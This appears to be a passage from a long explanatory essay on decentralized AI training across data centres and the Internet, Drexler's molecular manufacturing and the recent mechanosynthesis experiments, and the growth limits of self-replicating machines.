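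Developers also divide a large model itself between chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the model's layers, passes its results to the next chip and later receives corrections from it. Splitting a single layer between chips takes even more communication, so developers usually keep each layer within one server. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), data centres offer delays of a few microseconds and bandwidths of hundreds of gigabits per second, while Internet users typically have delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds and bandwidths of hundreds of megabits per second.

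Keeping all the copies synchronized also makes a training run fragile, since one failed chip can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

The speed of light is the smallest of these problems because training steps are long. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds, and a signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The ratio of delay to step time would be 0.005, far lower than a chip's.

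Bandwidth would be harder to provide. To exchange gradients for a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 0.2 seconds, neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen training by at most 5 percent.

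Some companies already train this way on a smaller scale. *Multicluster training* reports that Google trained Gemini at several sites and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. It describes a Microsoft network that carries up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design needs. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. Separate sites need more permits and have more connections that can fail, and future training methods may need more communication than current ones.

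Larger runs would eventually reach a limit even inside one building. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data begins to restrict training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic steps (usually on 8- or 16-bit numbers), and delays create a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹. Batches must run one after another, and each takes some minimum time, so only a limited number fit into a run of a few months. Larger batches would raise both limits.

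The 10-gigawatt design depends on this remedy. Its 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic steps already exceed the first limit, and it uses batches of 1.1 billion word fragments, compared with 63 million for DeepSeek-V3. Above a certain batch size, however, extra text hardly improves each adjustment.

### How to exchange less

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the Internet. Communities cannot lay thousands of kilometres of private fibre, so they have to send less data.

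Most of their methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of chips starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find the total change. The groups average these changes and use the result, plus some momentum from earlier rounds, to update a shared model. Exchanging changes every H steps instead of every step cuts the data sent by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

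This works because parameters change slowly, so a copy from a few steps ago is still close to the current one. Gradients, as Avraham and colleagues explain, vary sharply from one step to the next, so an old gradient is nearly useless. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, uses the slow change in parameters to exchange one portion of the model at a time in the background while training continues.

Both versions still make the groups keep pace with one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes their exchanges as bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow machines, and replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses a central program to combine updates from whichever groups are ready. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and a failed group can rejoin later.

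The decoupled version's main advantage is that it copes with broken hardware. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88 percent of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives 27 percent for conventional training that can't continue without them.

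Douillard reports that the method cut the bandwidth needed between eight simulated data centres from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In real training runs, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models. The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States.

### What scattered computers have trained so far

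Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run over the Internet, open to anyone with suitable hardware. Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This made each exchange 146 times smaller, and exchanging every 30 steps instead of every step reduced the traffic another thirtyfold.

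Avraham and colleagues instead divided their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages so that no participant had to hold the whole model. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage averaged a random 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most with consumer graphics cards, and the run continued as their owners joined and left.

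| Run | Parameters | Computers at one time | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 groups of 8 chips | not stated | computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 groups of at least 8 chips | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | about 60 contributors' and 44 of the company's | at least 200 Mb/s down | 63% of a data centre's |
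| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | over 20 times faster than conventional exchange |

The percentages measure different things. Covenant's 94.5 percent is the share of time its chips spent computing rather than communicating. Pluralis's 63 percent is the amount of text the machines processed as a share of what data-centre chips with the same total computing power would have processed. Neither figure measures how much the model learned from each piece of text, which can fall when machines communicate less often.

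Covenant's connection speed limits probably apply to each chip, not to each group of eight. Its compression figures imply that each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second, but Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The participants were far from ordinary households, since eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

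The finished model is respectable but not advanced. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly better than the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Consilience 40B, an earlier model trained over the Internet, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

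Using many more groups could make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight under DiLoCo is like losing a third of the computing power. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same quality. Eight groups did better in the decoupled experiments, matching conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the paper finds that their results improve relative to conventional training as models grow. Nobody has tested the extrapolation from eight groups to 10,000.

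### Running a model on distant machines

Running a trained model across scattered sites is easier than training one that way, as long as each site has a complete copy, because the sites can answer different requests without exchanging anything. Developers also use this arrangement during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours its better attempts. In 2025, more than 800 machines generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, generating these attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. In such runs, the machines can use a version of the model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for the latest one.

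Splitting one copy between distant machines is slower, because each word fragment has to pass through all the layers before the model can start on the next. If a model like Pluralis-8B ran on seven machines, with a 30-millisecond delay after each one, it could produce only about five fragments per second for any one user. Bandwidth would hardly matter, since the 5,120 numbers that pass between stages for each fragment would take less than half a millisecond to send at 200 megabits per second. Sharing the machines among many users would keep the machines busy, but no user would get answers any faster.

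### How far Internet training could grow

Epoch AI thinks training over the Internet could technically reach the scale of leading models, but doubts that organizers can find enough computers. As of December 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as xAI's Grok 4. The computing they used had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

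To judge whether decentralized training could catch up with centralized training, Epoch AI looked at other networks that pooled many people's computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic steps per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ steps in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ steps. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs probably won't catch up this decade.

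The comparison with Bitcoin suggests that payment matters more than spare capacity. Volunteers might lend a computer they already own, but few would buy eight data-centre chips without expecting a return, and an investor with billions of dollars could build a more efficient data centre instead. Avoiding regulation may be another reason to scatter the work. Many proposals for monitoring AI assume that advanced training needs a few large, visible sites, and Epoch AI warns that successful training over the Internet would weaken those proposals.

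### Compact machines or loosely linked ones

Distance slows a calculation severely when each step depends on the one before. A calculation with a trillion such steps takes about 17 minutes on a single gigahertz chip. If every step had to wait for data from the far side of the Earth, it would take more than 2,000 years. Weather simulations have a milder form of the problem, because each region needs its neighbours' latest values at every step. Machines that are close together are also better suited to controlling a robot or following one long chain of reasoning quickly.

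But compact machines are hard to cool. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a solid ball producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, cooled only by radiation from its surface, could have a radius of no more than 29 centimetres, even at a surface temperature of 3,600 kelvins. Running reversible logic at 3 percent of full speed would cut the heat about a thousandfold, so the radius could be about a thousand times greater. A signal would then take about 30 times as many steps to cross the ball, even though each step would be longer. The larger machine would do more computing in total but be less able to act as a unit.

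Loosely linked machines suit work that divides into separate parts, such as testing possible drugs, answering many people's questions or trying different approaches to a proof. AI agents could cooperate on such work by exchanging written messages. A page of text is only about 24,000 bits, and a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent works for minutes between messages. A large group could act much more slowly than its members, as companies and governments do. Motes would have difficulty taking part, because few have the memory for a useful model or the wireless links to receive one.

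The decentralized training runs are weaker evidence that scattered machines can think as one than they first appear. Covenant's participants each had a complete copy of the model, and the finished version is small enough to run on one of the chips that trained it, so it doesn't need scattered machines to think. Pluralis-8B comes closer, because every piece of training text passed through machines in several places, but its training was more than a third less efficient than it would have been in a data centre.

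Light-speed delay alone would not prevent Covenant's style of training in a swarm of machines around the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a signal would take about 17 minutes to reach the opposite side of the swarm. Groups that trained for 20 minutes and then waited for every update would still spend more than half their time computing, given enough bandwidth. Longer rounds would reduce the share of time spent waiting, but if the rounds were too long, the copies of the model would become too different to average usefully. A conversation across the swarm would be much less practical, because every reply would take over half an hour.

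## Building computers atom by atom

The densest memory described earlier stores a bit in about ten atoms, so a factory making it would have to put nearly every atom in the right place. No existing factory can do this for anything as complicated as a computer. Drexler made the best-known proposal for a factory that could. Scientists have argued about the proposal since the 1980s, mostly without experiments, but in 2025 and 2026 a Canadian company carried out some of its basic steps.

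### Molecules on an assembly line

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas move randomly and react when they collide in a suitable way. Drexler suggested in 1981 that a machine could instead press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object being built. The molecule would bond there and the machine would pull away, a process called mechanosynthesis. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described hypothetical assemblers that would use it to build almost anything, and *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, presented designs and calculations for molecular manufacturing.

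The later designs are factories rather than free-roaming robots. Drexler described one in an exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Its smallest devices bond molecules into small parts. Conveyors carry these to larger devices, which join them into larger parts, and so on up to a finished product, which could be another factory. Drexler expected each of the smallest devices to carry out about a million reactions per second, because their parts travel shorter distances. If a mechanism shrinks a millionfold and its parts still move at the same speed, each movement takes a millionth of the time.

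His computers would also be mechanical, using the sliding rods mentioned earlier. Each rod is about a nanometre wide and has small knobs, and other knobbed rods cross it at right angles. Each crossing rod has two positions, which stand for 0 and 1, and its knob blocks the first rod in only one of them. The first rod can slide only if no crossing rod blocks it, so the arrangement works as a logic gate, and the first rod's new position serves as an input to other gates. Drexler estimated that a processor with a million such gates would fit into a cube 400 nanometres wide and perform a billion instructions per second on less than 100 nanowatts, roughly what one of the swimming robots uses. Most steps would be reversible, so they could release less heat than the Landauer limit. Nobody has built one of these gates at that size.

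### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work. First, a reaction involves many atoms besides the one being added, and a machine would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. Second, the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not come off again.

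Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, bring molecules together in the right position without gripping every atom, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins one unit at a time. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to control where the molecule goes.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water, and chemistry in water can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He also asked how a machine would detect a damaged enzyme or correct a mistake. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Its machinery would keep reactive molecules apart until the right moment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions, and spare parts would take over from broken ones. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will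 produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the reactions that work reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Smalley's objection about fingers failed because Drexler's designs had no fingers. His point about the list of suitable reactions was much stronger. Drexler had calculations suggesting that many such reactions exist, but in 2003 he had hardly any experiments to support them.

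### Shaking arms and rubbing surfaces

Atoms at room temperature never keep still, so a molecular arm shakes. Its tip typically strays from its intended position by

distance = √(kT ÷ stiffness)

in each direction. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The tip would then rarely reach the wrong atom. An arm a hundred times softer would shake ten times as much and could not pick out one atom from its neighbours. Drexler therefore wanted to build with diamond-like materials, which are very stiff.

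The British physicist Richard Jones thought this calculation covered too little. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, points out that *Nanosystems* applies it only to the tip of a positioning arm. The tip must be steady, but a machine could still fail if its other parts or its mounting shook too much, and only simulations of whole machines at realistic temperatures would show whether this happens. Jones also worried about friction, because small machines have more surface for their volume and surfaces at that scale attract one another strongly.

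Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle replied to this kind of criticism in their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They noted that the physicist Richard Feynman had already discussed sticking in 1959, when he suggested running tiny bearings without oil, and that Drexler had analysed the shapes of suitable bearings in 1987. So the designers knew about the problem, but a calculation for one bearing doesn't establish that thousands would run together.

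Jones preferred to learn from biology. His article *The future of nanotechnology* sets out Drexler's contrary view that cells are made of soft materials and shaped by the accidents of evolution, so engineers with better materials should easily outdo them. Jones answered that evolution has suited cells to warm water, where constant jostling is unavoidable. Proteins use this jostling to fold and move, whereas a rigid machine has to resist it. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that supporters seriously underestimate the difficulty, especially for machines that must work in ordinary surroundings. He did not rule out success at 3 kelvins in a very good vacuum.

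Critics also doubted that small pieces of diamond would stay diamond. In *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, one side pointed out that the outer atoms of a tiny diamond sphere rearrange into graphite. The other side replied that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond with its surface covered in hydrogen, survives melting at 270 °C. Whether a piece stays diamond therefore depends on its shape and covering, and a designer has to check each part separately.

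Probably the most useful criticism came from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, agreed that computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules was a valid idea. But he wrote that *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for each material, and that nobody had yet carried out even its simplest reaction, the mechanical removal of one hydrogen atom. He expected such methods to work for a narrow range of materials and rejected the claim that an assembler could make virtually anything. Some supporters said at the time that a well-funded project could produce a factory within a decade.

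### The 2006 review

In molecular self-assembly, parts drift together and stick where they fit, as water molecules do when they form ice. The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether this process could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The council's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, said that it could, for products of moderate complexity. The council's committee also chose to examine Drexler's more ambitious proposal.

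The committee found no physical law that ruled out the proposal, but it also found no good way to judge it. The calculations used accepted science, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the underlying ideas. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the models. For comparison, it mentioned Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, which engineers eventually built, and studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

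The report also weakened Smalley's argument about how much biological chemistry depends on water. It noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in ordinary watery surroundings, and that researchers had found enzymes that work at unusually high temperatures and pressures. However, this doesn't help the case for a factory that uses no enzymes.

### Removing a chosen hydrogen atom

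CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa has since done the kind of experiment that Moriarty and the committee wanted. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company was formerly Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its recent papers. Its first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), introduced molecules that stand on a silicon surface and present a carbon atom bonded to two hydrogens, nearly the smallest building block for carbon structures.

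The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope. This normally moves a sharp metal probe over a surface, close enough for a small current to cross the gap, and maps the atoms from the current. Researchers rarely know the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the probe, so they can't reliably predict how the probe will react. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon tens of nanometres across, and tall molecules stand on the surface below it. The team can use each molecule both to map the silicon above and to react with it. For the next step, they move the probe over a fresh molecule.

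The core of each tool molecule is an adamantane cage with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs attach it to the surface, and two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium under a cap of iodine. To remove a hydrogen atom from the silicon, the team raised the voltage to knock off the iodine, exposing a highly reactive carbon atom at the top. They lined this atom up with the chosen hydrogen and set the voltage to zero so only movement could drive the reaction. Then they brought the two sides 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer and pulled back. If a new image showed no change, they tried again 50 picometres deeper.

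In this example, the hydrogen came off the silicon at a distance of 350 picometres. Hydrogen bonds more strongly to the tool's carbon than to silicon, by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. An energy barrier keeps the hydrogen on the silicon while the tool is farther away, but the barrier disappears as the tool approaches, and the hydrogen then stays with the tool.

At 4.4 kelvins, the team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, but only 20 of those were the atom they had aimed at. In the one failure, the tool broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. A second removal beside the first worked in all 24 attempts, 21 of them on target. Moriarty had identified this hydrogen-removal reaction as missing 20 years earlier.

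### Placing carbon atoms

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same tool at 4 kelvins to add atoms. They prepared each site by using voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, one on either side of a trough in the silicon. They then pressed the tool's pair of carbon atoms against the site with no voltage applied. In their simulations, one carbon bonds to the silicon, the pair's bond to the germanium breaks as the tool withdraws, and the free end of the pair drops across the trough and bonds to the other side.

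They could also add a second pair of carbon atoms on top of the first to make a four-atom chain. They built two of these chains side by side to test how well the steps combine.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Third pair, to lengthen one into a chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Fourth pair, to lengthen the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

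Multiplying the rates gives a 70 percent chance of completing all eight atoms without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvins. The microscope cannot identify the atoms directly, so the team inferred what they were from comparisons with simulated images and from changes in how each tool performed after it released its carbon.

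Preparing the site mattered a great deal. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, without a layer of hydrogen to limit where the carbon could go. The tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool succeeded in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvins and all 100 at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence. When one removal left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they picked it up with another tool, a simple form of error correction.

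All of this work was slow. The papers focus on how often a step succeeds, but each placement uses up one tool molecule and requires a new image after every approach. This kind of microscope often takes a minute or more per image, so several minutes per placement is a reasonable guess. Software may help; AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials.

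### Which objections survive

These results answer the objection about fingers, at least for the reactions tested, because one rigid molecule delivers the carbon and releases it when a different bond breaks. They also contradict Smalley's claim that simple mechanical motion mostly gives the wrong reaction, since the tools moved along a single line and usually gave the right one. The reactions used no water or enzymes, and the product sat on a silicon crystal.

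His "very, very short list" has held up better. So far the company has shown that it can remove hydrogen or silicon from silicon, and add carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs. The near-even split on bare silicon is what he warned about. Theory also failed to predict the outcome. In calculations, the bond that has to hold is slightly weaker than the bond that has to break, by about 1 percent or less, yet the bond that has to break is usually the one that does. Chemists may have to find many useful reactions by trial and error.

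The experiments do little to resolve Jones's objections. They took place in the cold and vacuum where he thought the idea might work, and a large laboratory instrument did the positioning. Chemists have built molecular arms that pick up a molecule and put it down elsewhere, such as one that David Leigh's group described in 2016, but nobody has yet used one to build the stiff solids that Drexler's machines require. A factory would also have to reload its tools after every reaction, whereas the company's team moves on to an unused tool.

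The vacuum may be harder to do without than the cold. The pressure in Barrera's apparatus was below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ millibars, less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, stray gas would take more than an hour to cover a clean surface with one layer of molecules, even if every molecule stuck. In air, the same amount of gas reaches the surface in a few billionths of a second. A factory that uses such reactive tools would have to work inside a sealed container and take in purified materials, so it couldn't directly convert the soil or rock around it into computers.

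### How mistakes add up

If each placement fails with probability p, the chance of making n placements without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 93 percent success rate of the first carbon pair, ten placements in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row succeed about once in a thousand tries. Building a swimming robot's 500-bit memory at ten atoms per bit would take roughly 2,500 placements of carbon pairs. Even at the best rate, 97 percent, only about one attempt in 10³⁰ would have no mistakes.

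*Nanosystems* set a target of fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ reactions. Experiments are still very far from demonstrating such a low rate. The redesigned tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, but a tool that failed 1 percent of the time would produce the same record about one time in five. Demonstrating an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ by counting failures would take more than 10¹⁵ attempts.

A factory could manage with less accurate tools if it checked its work, as cells do when they copy DNA. The copying enzyme picks a wrong letter about once in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce the error rate to about one in a billion or less. A factory could also sort the parts at each stage and use only the good ones, as the National Research Council suggested. If a part has a million atoms and the tools misplace one atom in ten million, about nine parts out of ten will be perfect. Finding the defective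 parts is difficult because the test has to detect a single misplaced atom and keep up with production.

Some errors would remain in any case. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, so even an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would leave 50 million of them out of place. A computer of that size would have to work despite faulty parts, as Drexler acknowledged.

### A gram in 1.6 billion years

Suppose an arm does reach Drexler's speed and places a million carbon atoms per second. The time it takes to build a gram is

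5 × 10²² atoms ÷ 10⁶ atoms per second = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 1.6 billion years. A solid carbon device the size of one swimming robot would take 20,000 years. Very small products are more practical. A solid cube 400 nanometres wide, the size of Drexler's mechanical processor, has about 10¹⁰ atoms, and one arm could finish it in around three hours.

Building anything larger takes many arms. A factory would need about 14 trillion of them working at once to build a gram in an hour. If each arm and its supports occupied a cube 100 nanometres wide, all of them would fit into 14 cubic millimetres. Energy would not be a serious obstacle. If every placement wasted as much energy as it takes to break a strong chemical bond, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, building a gram would take 30,000 joules, or 8 watts for an hour.

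Even with more microscopes, production would not come close to that output. Engineers have built chips with over a thousand microscope probes side by side. But even a million probes, each placing one pair of carbon atoms per minute, would take nearly 50 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon.

### What DNA and chip factories already do

Two existing technologies make very small structures in large numbers without positioning each molecule separately. The first is DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006. A chemist mixes a long strand of DNA, about 7,000 letters, with about 200 short strands in salty water, then heats the mixture and lets it cool. Each short strand matches two or more separate stretches of the long one and pulls them together, so the long strand folds into a planned shape about 100 nanometres across.

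A typical drop of 50 microlitres yields about 300 billion copies in a couple of hours. Each copy has nearly half a million atoms, so the drop assembles around 2 × 10¹³ atoms per second, the same rate as 20 million of Drexler's arms. This doesn't count the work of making the strands. Warming the drop takes about 15 joules. It holds only a few millionths of a gram of product, so the energy used is 6 million joules per gram.

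DNA origami has many defects. In 2018, researchers in Munich measured how often individual short strands were present and usable, and found rates from 48 percent at the edges of a shape to 95 percent at its centre. Even if all 200 strands in a shape reached 95 percent, only about one copy in 30,000 would be complete. Incomplete shapes still hold together because the other strands support them. DNA is too soft and slow for a fast computer, but it can hold other parts, such as carbon nanotubes, a few nanometres apart.

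Chip factories are still far ahead of atom-by-atom assembly for making computers. They project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, wash away part of the coating, and etch or add material where the silicon is exposed. Each flash of light defines billions of features at once. A large factory finishes about 100,000 wafers a month. At the transistor density of a leading AI chip, that is about 270 billion transistors a second.

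By common estimates, the factory uses one to two kilowatt-hours of electricity per square centimetre of wafer, or around 30 million joules per gram. Most of that gram is plain silicon underneath a thin working layer. A good process leaves about one fatal defect in every ten square centimetres, or one per 100 billion transistors. Chip designers include spare sections so a chip with a few faults can still be sold.

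| Method | Output | Energy per gram | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanosynthesis, 2026 | two carbon atoms per placement | not reported | 3–16% of placements |
| Drexler's arm (proposed) | 10⁶ atoms per second | 3 × 10⁴ J, if each atom costs one bond's energy | below 10⁻¹⁵ per reaction |
| DNA origami, one drop | 2 × 10¹³ atoms per second | 6 × 10⁶ J | 5–52% of strands |
| Chip factory | 2.7 × 10¹¹ transistors per second | 3 × 10⁷ J | one fatal defect per 10¹¹ transistors |

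Chip factories may eventually approach atomic precision just by continuing to shrink their features. In 2006 the National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features kept halving in size every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years. The narrowest wires have since shrunk from 90 nanometres to roughly 11, which is three halvings in 20 years instead of the four expected at that rate. Silicon transistors stop working before they reach atomic size, so chipmakers would also need a new kind of switch.

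Atomic placement could become useful much sooner for devices that need only a few precisely placed atoms. Barrera and colleagues describe how other groups use a microscope's current to remove hydrogen from silicon, then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. This method has produced transistors based on a single phosphorus atom, as well as parts for quantum computers. The gas molecules land in random orientations, and the method has achieved exact placement with very few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. Mechanosynthesis might make exact placement possible with other elements, and a valuable enough device could justify hours of work on a handful of atoms.

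Filling the environment with such devices would require huge numbers of molecular arms. A chip factory makes transistors so quickly that, at the same rate, it would produce the 14 trillion arms for a gram-per-hour factory in under a minute. But it isn't precise enough to make them, because its wires are dozens of atoms wide and an arm would need nearly every atom in place. The first arms would therefore have to come from slow methods like those in Ottawa, and existing arms would have to build nearly all the rest.

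## Machines that copy themselves

Ordinary factories would be far too slow to fill the environment with computers. A factory that made a billion computers like the swimming robots every second would need more than 300,000 years to make the 10²² that would reach Freitas's heat limit. If each machine could instead build another every day, one machine would become 10²² in 73 days, after 73 doublings. Plans to spread machines through matter therefore tend to rely on self-replicators, which build working copies of themselves from materials and energy in their surroundings.

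### What a self-replicator needs

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using one plan in two ways. His machine has a constructor, which reads a plan and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates the plan without interpreting it. A controller runs the two in order and puts the new plan into the new machine. The plan covers these three parts but doesn't need to include itself, because the copier duplicates it.

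Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Ribosomes and enzymes build the cell's parts, other enzymes copy its DNA, and the DNA is the description. The DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* is about 4.6 million letters long, or about 9 million bits. That is small by computing standards but about 18,000 times the memory of a swimming robot.

Von Neumann imagined his machine working in a store full of ready-made parts. A machine outside such a store has to make every part from raw materials, a requirement that engineers call closure. Robots that could make all their parts except computer chips could multiply only as fast as somebody supplied the chips. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle treat such dependence as a safety feature, since a replicator that needs an artificial ingredient or instructions broadcast from outside can't spread by itself. The machines must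 also be reliable, because a population grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one working copy before it breaks down.

### From one speck to the whole biosphere

The basic growth formula is

mass after time t = starting mass × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that tiny replicators able to eat almost anything could destroy the living world within days, a danger that became known as the "grey goo" problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first detailed attempt to calculate how fast this destruction could happen.

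His smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. He assumed it could copy itself in 100 seconds, using arms as fast as Drexler's. He estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. With no other constraints, one replicator could grow to that mass in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours. This assumes that each new part starts work before the rest of the copy is ready. If every copy has to be finished first, growth takes 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, or three hours.

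The copying time is the most speculative number here. Even if a single arm placed one pair of carbon atoms per minute, which is probably faster than the microscopes in Ottawa work, it would need 67 years to assemble 70 million atoms.

### Travel and scarce elements

Replicators that have consumed everything within reach must move on. Freitas assumed a top speed of 10 metres per second, which is roughly the average wind speed and close to the maximum for such tiny flyers. At that speed, spreading over the Earth from one place would take about a month. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of starting points, so a million evenly spaced ones would reduce it to 40 minutes. Travel time would therefore seriously slow replicators that escaped from one laboratory, but not those that started all over the Earth.

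Crowding slows growth too. Machines in the middle of a patch have no raw material left, so only those at the edge keep copying themselves. The edge advances at a steady speed, so the area covered grows with the square of time instead of exponentially.

Scarce elements can also slow copying. Freitas compared three published designs for parts of molecular machines with the composition of the Earth's crust and of the human body, which he took as typical of life. The last column shows how many times longer copying could take while a machine gathers enough of the element from whichever of the two sources is richer in it.

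| Element | Machine designs | Living matter | Crust | Copying time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% | 0.032% | up to 3 |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.026% | 28% | up to 2 |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% | up to 19 |
| Sulphur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | up to 41 |

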